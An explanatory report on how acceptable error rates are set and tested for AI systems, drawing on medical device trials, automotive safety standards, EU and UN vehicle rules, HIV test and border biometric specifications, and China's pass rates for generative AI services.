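A test result is only as reliable as the reference labels, the answers that the testers treat as correct. In an earlier laboratory study, an almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97 per cent, meaning that it missed 3 per cent of cases. IDx-DR missed about 13 per cent in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the labels. In the laboratory, the experts had graded the same flat images that the software used, so the software could not be marked wrong for missing signs of disease that those images did not show. In the trial, the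 reading centre had better images covering more than twice the area, which made its labels more reliable.

Even the trial's labels depended on the method used to produce them. Scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 participants, but the expert readers identified only 6 of them from photographs. The provider of the benefit system would have a similar problem if it used caseworkers' past decisions as labels, because the test would count the system's output as correct whenever it repeated a caseworker's mistake.

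Enrichment, deliberately recruiting people who are likely to have the condition, can also distort the results. Partway through the IDx-DR trial, the clinics began recruiting patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases. Of these patients, 32 per cent had the disease, compared with 19 per cent of the other participants, and they supplied 101 of the 198 cases.

Severe disease is usually easier to detect, so a sample with many severe cases can overstate sensitivity. This may have happened with IDx-DR, which missed only cases below a certain grade of severity. The researchers corrected the specificity figure for enrichment but planned no such correction for sensitivity, although the FDA's summary describes both as corrected. They found no significant effect of blood sugar on sensitivity, but 198 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

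Enrichment also raises the share of positive results that are correct, which was 73 per cent in the trial. In a clinic where 10 per cent of patients had the disease, only about half of positive results would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

### What later devices inherited

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it also wrote rules for later devices of the same type. According to Innolitics, the rules require manufacturers to test sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under the expected conditions of use and to report confidence intervals, but set no minimum for any of these measures.

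The goals have varied between devices. The FDA cleared a competing system for the same purpose in November 2022, and Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists its goals as a sensitivity above 82 per cent and a specificity above 87 per cent. The system could miss slightly more cases than IDx-DR but had to raise fewer false alarms. Its manufacturer reported about 93 and 91 per cent, which would have met either pair of goals. Neither the disease nor the regulation can have determined the goals, since both were the same for the two systems.

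A later version of IDx-DR had to show substantial equivalence to the previous version rather than meet a fixed performance goal, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. The manufacturer supported this claim with data from the original trial. Reusing old test data saves time and allows a direct comparison, but the evidence is weaker if the developers have already learned from those cases, because the new version may then do better on them than on new patients.

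The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of which the FDA cleared as substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technology and performance testing. A performance goal that one company negotiated for its first trial can therefore influence a whole line of later devices.

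Manufacturers still run new trials when a device changes substantially. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 trial of IDx-DR's successor, which used a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina. The FDA again gave input on the endpoints and statistics. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three prospective studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Several of these researchers work for the manufacturer, so it matters that a separate reading centre supplied the reference answers.

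### No worse than current practice: the Swedish mammography trial

Where a good method already exists, a manufacturer can compare its device with that method instead of a fixed goal. The manufacturer then needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest shortfall that still counts as "no worse". A margin of zero would be impractical because no finite trial can show that two methods are exactly equal.

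Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, used this approach in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice there. In the other group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them spot cancers.

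The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Readers overlook some of these cancers, and others grow after the screening. The rate is a useful measure of harm because it counts cancers diagnosed after a woman received a clear result.

The margin was 20 per cent, so AI-supported screening would pass if the data ruled out a ratio of 1.20 or more between the rate with AI and the rate without it. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just below 1.20, so the trial succeeded.

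A margin of 20 per cent on a rate of 1.76 per 1,000 allows 35 additional interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. The trial's best estimate is 21 fewer per 100,000, but the data are compatible with anything from about 62 fewer to 32 more. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this outcome, but does not show that it reduces interval cancers.

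With a margin of 10 per cent, the same results would have failed. A trial designed for that margin would have needed almost 400,000 women, nearly four times as many, assuming the two methods were equally good. Larger trials cost more, which encourages researchers to choose wide margins, as it encouraged IDx to choose a wide gap between its two figures. A 20 per cent margin may be reasonable if AI frees radiologists for other patients, and Gommers and colleagues report a lower reading workload. But that argument should include the 35 additional cancers, because the percentage alone does not show how much harm the margin allows.

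Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI-supported screening and 73.8 per cent without it, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Together, the rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed during the follow-up period without AI. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to unnecessary treatment for some women. Measuring only sensitivity would not have revealed this uncertainty.

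A comparison with current practice also carries over the faults of that practice. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 4 per cent of entitled applicants today, a 20 per cent margin would let the benefit system wrongly refuse 4.8 per cent, or 800 more in every 100,000. If they wrongly refuse 15 per cent, the same margin would allow 18 per cent. The error rate can rise further if each new product is compared with the last. Three successive products, each 20 per cent worse than the one before, would raise it by 73 per cent, although each had passed its own trial. Comparing every new product with the original method, or adding a fixed upper limit, would prevent this.

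### Current FDA guidance

The FDA's general guidance on testing AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. It covers what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency made finalising the draft one of its top priorities for the coming year.

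The draft addresses several of the weaknesses described above. Manufacturers should explain how they collected their data, where the reference labels came from, and whether the test data are independent of the training data and representative of patients. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* notes that manufacturers may clean training data but should not clean test data. For the benefit system, that would rule out removing the unreadable payslips before the final test. The draft also includes recommendations for studies whose design depends on how the person and the device perform together, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA makes draft guidance available on lifecycle management and marketing submission recommendations*. These recommendations all concern the quality of the evidence, and the manufacturer still has to propose and defend the error rate.

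Performance goals are harder to set for generative AI, which produces free text or images. A chatbot that answers patients' questions can be partly right or leave out an important warning, so its answers are hard to classify as true or false positives. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no generative AI device that the FDA had authorised for sale. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about such devices. The paper proposes a "competency-based approach", according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

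The paper also sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asks the FDA to use these two scales to decide how much evidence a device needs, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The scales could help explain why one device should meet a stricter limit than another, but someone would still have to attach figures to them.

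The International Electrotechnical Commission has begun work on two international standards, IEC 63450 for testing AI-enabled medical devices and IEC 63521 for evaluating the performance of those that use machine learning.

### European device law and the AI Act

Under European device law, manufacturers also set their own performance thresholds, except for some laboratory tests for which the EU has set minimum performance. Manufacturers must plan their clinical evaluation in advance and specify the parameters they will use to judge whether the balance of benefit and risk is acceptable, given the state of the art in medicine. A notified body then examines the reasoning and the evidence. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally needs this review, which makes AI software of this kind high-risk under the AI Act.

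MDCG 2025-6, non-binding guidance that the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board issued in June 2025, explains how the AI Act interacts with EU medical device law. It treats the laws as complementary, so a manufacturer has to meet both but can use one quality management system and one set of technical documentation. A sensitivity goal that the manufacturer set for the clinical evaluation can also serve as one of the "prior defined" metrics and thresholds in Article 9(8) of the AI Act.

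The AI Act adds duties that a good clinical result does not automatically satisfy. The manufacturer must consider fundamental rights, declare the system's accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, and show that it is robust. If a retinal screening system met its overall goal but missed far more disease in one ethnic group, the notified body would have to consider possible discrimination as well as the clinical risk.

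The 2026 amendment left medical devices subject to both device law and the AI Act. The AI Act's requirements apply to them only from August 2028 and generally exempt devices already on sale, so for some years many devices in use will have error rates that notified bodies judged under device law alone. The joint standards that the Commission must now request could be more specific. A standard for retinal screening software, for example, could include a minimum sensitivity, because its drafters would know the disease, the patients and how earlier products performed.

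## How automotive safety standards set failure limits

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, has set numerical failure limits for electronic hardware since its first edition in 2011. Functional safety means safety when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. If a camera system mistakes a cyclist for a shadow without malfunctioning, a different standard applies, ISO 21448, and the manufacturer has to derive the limit itself.

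### Integrity levels and hardware targets

Under ISO 26262, engineers start with a hazard, such as a power steering motor turning the wheels by itself, and rate it on three scales for each driving situation in which it could occur.

| Scale | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Severity | S1: light or moderate injuries; S2: severe injuries, survival probable; S3: survival uncertain, or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | E1: very rare situations; E2: less than 1% of operating time; E3: 1–10%; E4: more than 10% |
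| Controllability | C1: at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm; C2: 90–99%; C3: fewer than 90% |

A lookup table in the standard converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest. Adding the three digits gives the same result. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A, while lower totals require only ordinary quality management. Steering that moves by itself at motorway speed rates S3, E4 and C3, so it gets level D. The same fault in a system that works only at walking pace might rate S1, E3 and C2, which total 6, so it would need no integrity level.

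Controllability normally depends on a driver. In a driverless vehicle, engineers can count only on what other road users might do, so many hazards move up to C3. A hazard rated S3, E4 and C1 with a driver would rise from level B to level D.

The level determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the system. For hardware, it also sets a target for random failures, in which a part breaks through ageing or chance. Dangerous random failures must stay below one in 100 million hours of operation (10⁻⁸ per hour) at level D and one in 10 million (10⁻⁷ per hour) at levels B and C. Level A has no target. Each target applies to a single safety goal, such as "the steering must not move by itself", so a car has a separate allowance for each goal.

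Engineers normally calculate the rate from data on individual components. Suppose the parts that could make the steering move by itself fail 500 times per billion hours in total, and the controller's self-checks catch 99 per cent of these failures in time to switch off the motor. That leaves five uncaught failures per billion hours, half the level D limit. A million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would together have one or two uncaught failures annually.

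ISO 26262 uses these targets mainly to compare a new design with earlier ones, not as a measure of acceptable harm. A manufacturer may instead derive its target from field data on a similar, trusted design.

### Faults that the hardware target does not cover

Software does not wear out, but a programming error is present in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever an input triggers it, so component data cannot be used to predict how often it will cause a failure. ISO 26262 addresses such "systematic" faults through stricter design, review and testing methods at higher levels, and sets no failure rate for software. A processor's level D rating is therefore not evidence of how often a neural network running on it will overlook pedestrians.

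The network can miss a person in a dark coat even when its code runs exactly as the developers wrote it, on sound hardware. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, makes the same distinction. It defines functional safety in terms of malfunctions, and uses "operational safety" for hazards from functional insufficiencies, including false and missed detections.

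*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, assigns hardware failures to ISO 26262 and functional insufficiencies to ISO 21448. It divides the insufficiencies into gaps in the specification, such as a failure to anticipate a person pushing a sofa across the road, and shortcomings in the implementation, such as a camera that works poorly in low sun.

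The benefit system could also fail in both ways. A server crash is a hardware failure, and misreading an unusual payslip is a functional insufficiency. A provider that promised 99.99 per cent server availability would give no information about wrongful refusals.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". The manufacturer describes what the system should do and where, looks for its weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, and improves the design. It then tests known hazardous scenarios and searches for unknown ones. To decide when the remaining risk is low enough, the manufacturer needs an acceptance criterion and a validation target. The acceptance criterion is the tolerable risk, such as one death per billion kilometres. The validation target is the amount of testing that would support the claim that the system meets this criterion, such as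 a number of hours without a dangerous missed detection. A complete pass rule must also specify the confidence level and the driving conditions.

### Principles for choosing an acceptable risk

ISO 21448 does not supply the tolerable risk, but it refers to several established principles for choosing it.

"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) comes from British workplace safety law. A company must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than its benefit is worth. Suppose an extra sensor costs €50 per car and would prevent four deaths over the lifetime of 200,000 cars. That is €2.5 million per death prevented, which is comparable to the values European governments use to appraise road schemes, so the company should fit the sensor. If the sensor cost €1,000, each death prevented would cost €50 million, and the company could reasonably refuse. A manufacturer can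 use ALARP to decide when to stop improving a design, but ALARP does not produce an error rate by itself. In practice, regulators combine it with an upper limit on risk that applies whatever the cost.

French railway engineers developed the rule, known as GAMAB from its French name, that a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing one. If a town's buses injure two people per 10 million kilometres, the automated shuttles that replace them may injure no more than two over the same distance. The shuttles may injure more people at the doors and fewer in collisions, provided the total does not rise.

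Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), which also comes from railway engineering, starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, older children and young teenagers. The conventional figure is 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 10⁻⁵, assuming people are exposed to about 20 such systems. For someone who spends 400 hours a year in an automated car, the limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. Child mortality in much of Europe is now well below the conventional figure, so updating it would make the limit stricter.

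In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted the condition of a positive risk balance, which means that automated driving must cause less total harm than human driving. If automated cars prevented 100 deaths a year from drunk and tired driving but caused 20 deaths of a new kind, there would be 80 fewer deaths overall. The balance would be positive even if most of the 20 were cyclists who had faced little danger from the drivers the cars replaced. A manufacturer that considers this unfair needs a separate limit on harm to cyclists.

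A system can satisfy one principle and fail another. For example, MEM limits the risk to each individual, but GAMAB and a positive risk balance apply to total risk, much of which may fall on a few people.

### From road deaths to missed detections

Suppose a manufacturer wants a limit for one function of an automated car on British roads, the detection of people and objects in its path. It could derive the limit as follows:

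1. **Find the accident rate.** The Department for Transport counted 1,624 road deaths in Great Britain in 2023, when motor vehicles travelled about 334 billion miles, or 537 billion kilometres. That is about 3 deaths per billion kilometres.
2. **Choose a safety factor.** The manufacturer decides that its car should be three times as safe, which leaves 1 death per billion kilometres.
3. **Allocate a share to the function.** It gives detection 20 per cent of the total and keeps the rest for route planning, hardware failures, hacking and other causes. Detection may therefore cause 0.2 deaths per billion kilometres.
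4. **Convert to hours.** At an average of 50 km/h, a billion kilometres takes 20 million hours. The limit becomes one death per 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour.
5. **Convert deaths to errors.** The manufacturer estimates that somebody is on a collision course in 1 in 10 missed detections, that nothing else prevents the collision in half of those cases, and that 1 in 5 collisions is fatal. Only 1 missed detection in 100 then causes a death, so the system may have 10⁻⁶ missed detections per hour, or one in a million hours.

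The last step follows the guidance in ISO 21448, which similarly divides the tolerable rate of harm by the probabilities of exposure, of failure to control the situation and of serious injury. The death rate from step 4 happens to equal the hardware target for level D, but that target is a rate of electronic failures, which may harm nobody.

Only the first step is close to a plain fact. A manufacturer that chose a safety factor of 10 and allocated 10 per cent of the total to detection would get a limit of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ missed detections per hour. A manufacturer that aimed only to match existing traffic and allocated half the total to detection would get 7.5 × 10⁻⁶. The second limit is 50 times looser, although both manufacturers used the same accident data and the same estimates in step 5.

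Even the accident rate depends on the choice of comparison. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest comparing automated shuttles with buses, robotaxis with taxis, and automated freight between hubs with trucks. The national average covers all of these as well as motorcycles. The same limit per kilometre would also allow half as many deaths per hour in a city where traffic averages 25 km/h as in one where it averages 50 km/h.

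Accident statistics also include drivers who were drunk, asleep or speeding. If such drivers accounted for 40 per cent of deaths, the rate for everyone else would be about 1.8 per billion kilometres instead of 3, and the manufacturer's factor of 3 would fall to 1.8. Ciuffo and colleagues advise particular caution with fatal accidents, because the people involved in them do not represent the average careful driver. They suggest a stricter limit to compensate for weak data. They add that the public tolerates crashes by automated vehicles less readily than crashes by human drivers, and that tightening the criterion over time may be good practice.

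Step 3 assumes that the shares can simply be added. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that summing residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions, because the remaining hazards tend to occur in rare and unusual conditions. But they allow a manufacturer to split a criterion between components whose failures are sufficiently independent. If a camera and a radar each independently missed 1 pedestrian in 1,000, both would miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But if a condition such as heavy sleet blinded both sensors in 1 encounter in 10,000, the combined rate would be at least 100 times as high as calculated.

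The manufacturer must then show that the car meets the limit. Showing this by test driving alone would take millions of hours without a single dangerous miss.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

ISO/PAS 8800:2024, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, applies the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard because it needs less consensus. It has developers start with safety requirements for the whole vehicle, then set requirements for the AI component, and then work through the training and test data, the analysis of possible errors, testing, and monitoring after release. They collect the evidence in an assurance argument, a structured explanation of why the component is safe enough.

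The specification's most useful addition is probably its guidance on data. If the car must detect wheelchair users at night, the developers have to specify data that include enough examples of them, then check that the data they collected meet that requirement. The older standards give much less guidance on data because they were written mainly for systems whose behaviour engineers specify directly.

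ISO/PAS 8800 does not set an acceptable error rate for a model. The manufacturer has to derive a limit, such as one dangerous miss per million hours, and the machine-learning team has to relate that limit to something they can measure.

That is difficult because a detector usually processes many images every second. Suppose it processes 20 and misses a pedestrian in 5 per cent of them. A single miss hardly matters if the detector finds the pedestrian in the next image, a twentieth of a second later, but a run of misses is dangerous. If misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be about 1 in 10 trillion. But a coat that makes the pedestrian hard to see in the first image is still there in the tenth, so long runs are far more common. A developer therefore has to measure how misses cluster before it can say whether a 5 per cent miss rate per image is safe. The benefit system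 has no second chance to catch an error unless an official checks its recommendation.

### The figure in EU law

Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, a manufacturer must obtain type-approval for its automated driving system, meaning that a national authority approves the design before vehicles of that type go on sale. The manufacturer must define acceptance criteria and derive its validation targets from them. It must consider any available information on accidents, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art.

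In a footnote, the regulation gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, as an "indicative" criterion that "could be considered" when automated vehicles enter the market. This is not a legal limit, and the manufacturer may use another metric or method if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition is close to the GAMAB principle. Ciuffo and colleagues add that the manufacturer must justify how it derives its own criterion from the accident data.

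A vehicle that just met the EU figure would be only moderately safer than average British traffic, which has 3 deaths per billion kilometres, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour at 50 km/h. Ciuffo and colleagues confirm that the EU figure comes from aggregate accident data and is not adjusted for careful driving or modern safety technology.

The criterion is also hard to check in service. When the regulation took effect, the EU's small-series scheme capped each fully automated vehicle type at 1,500 registrations a year. If 1,500 robotaxis each operated for 3,000 hours a year, a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would mean about one death every two years. A year without a death would therefore be weak evidence that the fleet met the criterion.

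The regulation's latest amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), left the annex containing the footnote unchanged. It revised the scope, some definitions and the assessment rules, and added an annex on automated valet parking. It was also a step toward lifting the sales cap for valet parking.

Alongside the risk criterion, the 2022 regulation sets pass or fail requirements for particular traffic situations. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, it must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. When another vehicle cuts in, the duty to avoid a collision depends on the time to collision, which is how long the vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. The minimum time is:

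v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the maximum braking deceleration, ρ is the time before braking starts, and τ is the time braking takes to reach full force. For an ordinary automated car, the regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. If the difference in speed is 60 km/h, the car must avoid the collision whenever it has at least 1.64 seconds to do so, provided the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. No human driver reacts in 0.1 seconds, so the regulation requires a faster reaction than a human can achieve.

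These requirements are much easier to test than a death rate, but they cover only the situations the drafters foresaw. Ciuffo and colleagues describe the risk criterion as covering the remaining situations, including unusual conditions in which a system that meets every explicit requirement could still be unsafe.

For valet parking, the 2026 amendment requires the vehicle to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, at a maximum speed of 30 km/h. This requirement is practical because a slow car in a car park can nearly always stop in time. The approval authority, not the manufacturer, sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests.

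The regulation's documentation template also has entries for the acceptance criteria and the uncertainty of the results, so an official reviewing the file can see what the manufacturer counted as safe enough and how sure it is of the evidence.

### The competent and careful driver

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, which recognise each other's approvals. A parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, is a template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt through their own rules. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global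 rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects the binding regulation to take effect in January 2027.

The UN Regulation requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and to create no unreasonable risk, according to Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation*. It covers vehicles that drive themselves in all the conditions they are designed for and those that sometimes ask a driver to take over. The manufacturer must present a safety case, which contains its safety claims and the arguments and evidence for them, and an authority reviews it.

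The drafters chose not to set a universal error limit. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global template prescribed no single performance figure. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-fail criteria.

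Manufacturers are therefore largely left to work out what "competent and careful" means. A proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the standard, taking national differences into account. The manufacturer could compare the system with a reference driver or assess whether the system behaves as a careful driver would, and the proposal favors neither approach. The guidance was still under discussion in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

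An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157, shows how regulators can make a human standard testable. It covers cars that drive themselves on motorways but may hand control back to the driver. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation uses mathematical models to separate preventable accidents from unpreventable ones in three types of motorway event. The system must avoid the accidents classed as preventable. One model represents a skilled driver who needs 0.75 seconds to start braking after recognising the danger. Testers can simulate thousands of variations and get a clear answer for each, but the answer depends on the reaction time and braking force that the regulators chose.

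In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and for road safety to be better with these vehicles than without them. The first aim rules out the average driver as the benchmark, since the average includes people who drive dangerously. The second resembles a positive risk balance. The Act gives no accident rate for either aim, so a manufacturer would still need to derive one as above, preferably starting from the accidents of careful drivers.

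### How the AI Act reaches vehicles

Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars. The Act lists EU vehicle approval law in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2(2) exempts AI covered by the laws in that section from most of the Act, including the duties on accuracy, testing and documentation. Article 109 instead amends the general vehicle safety regulation, under which the Commission adopted its 2022 rules on automated driving. The amendment requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes further rules of that kind for AI safety components.

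A carmaker therefore has no duty under Article 15(3) to declare how often its system misses pedestrians, unless the Commission adds one to vehicle law. The amendment of March 2026 could have added this duty, but its recitals mention only technical progress, valet parking and alignment with the UN rules. When the Commission does act, it could require manufacturers to publish their acceptance criteria or to report detection rates separately for groups such as children and wheelchair users.

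## Where regulators have written the number themselves

Carmakers and most medical device manufacturers propose their own error limits, but in a few fields a public authority has set the figure. The EU has done so for HIV tests and for fingerprint and face matching at its external borders. China has set pass rates for chatbots, and aviation authorities publish a target for catastrophic failures of aircraft systems.

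### HIV tests

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) contains common specifications, the same legal instrument that the AI Act allows as a fallback, for laboratory tests in the highest risk class. These include tests for HIV and hepatitis. For a first-line HIV antibody test, whose positive results a laboratory can check with a second, confirmatory test, the main requirements are:

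| | Standard test | Rapid test |
|---|---|---|
| Specimens from infected people | at least 400 with HIV-1 and 100 with HIV-2 | the same |
| Missed infections allowed | none | none |
| Specimens from blood donors | at least 5,000 | at least 1,000 |
| Minimum specificity among donors | 99.5% | 99% |

The Commission did not explain the individual figures, but it makes sense to limit missed infections more strictly than false alarms. A missed infection can reach a patient through donated blood, whereas a confirmatory test can correct a false alarm. If 1 in 10,000 donors had HIV, a test with 99.5 per cent specificity would raise about 50 false alarms for each real case, so the laboratory would need the confirmatory test anyway. Confirmatory tests must produce no false positives among at least 200 donors.

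Allowing no misses in 500 specimens is a demanding rule. A test with a true miss rate of 1 per cent would have less than a 1 per cent chance of passing, and even one that missed 1 in 1,000 would fail about 39 per cent of the time. Passing shows with 95 per cent confidence that the true miss rate is no higher than about 0.6 per cent. The evidence for rare forms of the virus is much weaker, because the manufacturer needs only three specimens of each available HIV-1 subtype. At the same confidence level, detecting all three is compatible with a true sensitivity for that subtype as low as 37 per cent.

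The regulation also specifies how to count errors. The donors must come from at least two donation centres, and the manufacturer must use consecutive donations without excluding first-time donors. A false positive counts only if it recurs when the laboratory repeats the test. The manufacturer must compare its product directly with a state-of-the-art device that already carries the CE marking, and resolve disagreements between the two as far as possible through further tests, the patient's clinical record or later specimens. Most experts would accept the resulting reference answers, although errors that both devices make can go unnoticed.

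The regulation sets no percentage for the hardest cases, infections at the earliest stage, before antibody tests can reliably detect them. It requires only that sensitivity "represent the state of the art".

The Commission adopted the figures after consulting the Medical Device Coordination Group and in line with the opinion of a committee of member state representatives. Its general reasons were that harmonised standards did not cover the requirements and that the tests carry a significant risk for public health. The earlier EU rules, *Common Technical Specifications (CTS) for In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices*, date from 2002 and already set sensitivity and specificity requirements for tests that detect viruses. The Commission updated them where the state of the art had advanced.

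According to MedTech Dive, the manufacturers' trade association MedTech Europe complained during the consultation that some of the required specimens were very hard to obtain, but the Commission kept disputed parts of the text.

### Fingerprints and faces at the border

The Entry/Exit System (EES) records when non-EU nationals on short stays cross the EU's external borders. It checks their fingerprints and faces in two ways. Verification compares a traveller with one stored record, to confirm a claimed identity. Identification searches all the records for a match. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets limits for both:

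| Task | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| Verification by fingerprint | 0.05% | below 0.5% |
| Verification by face | 0.05% | below 1% |
| Identification by fingerprint | 0.1% | below 1.5% |
| Identification by face and fingerprint | 0.1% | below 1% |

Each row fixes one error rate and limits the other, so a supplier cannot pass just by lowering the decision threshold. At the face verification rates, a system would accept about 50 of every 100,000 impostors and reject fewer than 1,000 of every 100,000 genuine travellers.

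The identification limit is much harder to meet, even though it looks looser, because each search compares a sample with every stored record. In a database of 10 million people, one false match per 1,000 searches means roughly one per 10 billion comparisons.

The Commission also set quality requirements for the input. A live facial image must measure at least 600 by 800 pixels, with at least 120 pixels between the centres of the eyes, and fingerprints must meet a quality threshold when officers first record them. A limit of 1 per cent would mean little without such requirements, because a matcher that performs well on a sharp frontal photograph may do badly on a frame from a ceiling camera.

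Reference answers are unusually easy to obtain here. To measure false matches, the operator removes a traveller's own record and runs a search, so any match must be wrong. To measure missed matches, it puts the record back and checks whether the search finds it. The method is imperfect because an impostor could already be in the database under another name, so the decision calls the genuine comparisons "assumed".

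eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border databases, must measure accuracy at least monthly on a representative sample of real crossings. The decision gives no sample size and requires no confidence bound. Computers can generate thousands of comparisons from a few travellers, but these are not independent, so a large number of comparisons can still be weak evidence about travellers in general.

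The law establishing the EES instructed the Commission to specify the quality and use of the biometrics. A committee of member states approved the specifications, and the European Data Protection Supervisor gave an opinion. The Commission justified having specifications by citing the importance of reliable biometric data, but did not explain why it chose 1 per cent rather than 2. It was in a stronger position than most regulators because an EU agency was going to develop the system, so the figures work much like a buyer's specification.

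### Pass rates for chatbots in China

In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document, TC260-003, with pass rates for generative AI services. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated it into English. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It contains these checks:

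| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

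An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. These include inciting subversion of the state, discrimination, breach of privacy and, for sensitive services such as medical information, gross inaccuracy. The limit on unnecessary refusals prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

The standard is labelled GB/T, which means it is recommended, but its introduction links it to the filing and registration of services that can influence public opinion. The only pass mark in the main requirements is the 90 per cent rule for answers. The sample sizes and other pass marks are in an appendix "for reference", whereas the 2024 document had them in its main text. The drafters included state institutes, universities and companies that provide such services, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The introduction refers to establishing "safety baselines" but contains no reason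 for choosing 90 per cent.

The pass rule for answers compares the sample result directly with the limit, so a model passes if it gives no more than 100 unacceptable answers to a random sample of 1,000 questions. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is exactly 90 per cent has about a 53 per cent chance of passing. A model with a true rate of 89 per cent, which should fail, passes about 17 per cent of the time. If its provider could repeat the test with fresh samples, it would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in four attempts.

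The standard reduces this problem by requiring a model to reach 90 per cent on both the manual and the automated check. If the samples were independent and both methods judged correctly, a model at exactly 90 per cent would pass both about 28 per cent of the time. The 2024 document had three such checks, by hand, by keyword and by classification software, which would have reduced the figure to about 15 per cent.

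In the IDx-DR retinal screening trial, by contrast, a device with a true sensitivity exactly at the 75 per cent limit would have had only a 2.5 per cent chance of passing on that measure. If the Chinese standard required 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was above 90 per cent, a provider would need at least 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000. More good models would then fail. A model with a true rate of 92 per cent passes the existing check 99 per cent of the time but would pass the stricter one only about 70 per cent of the time.

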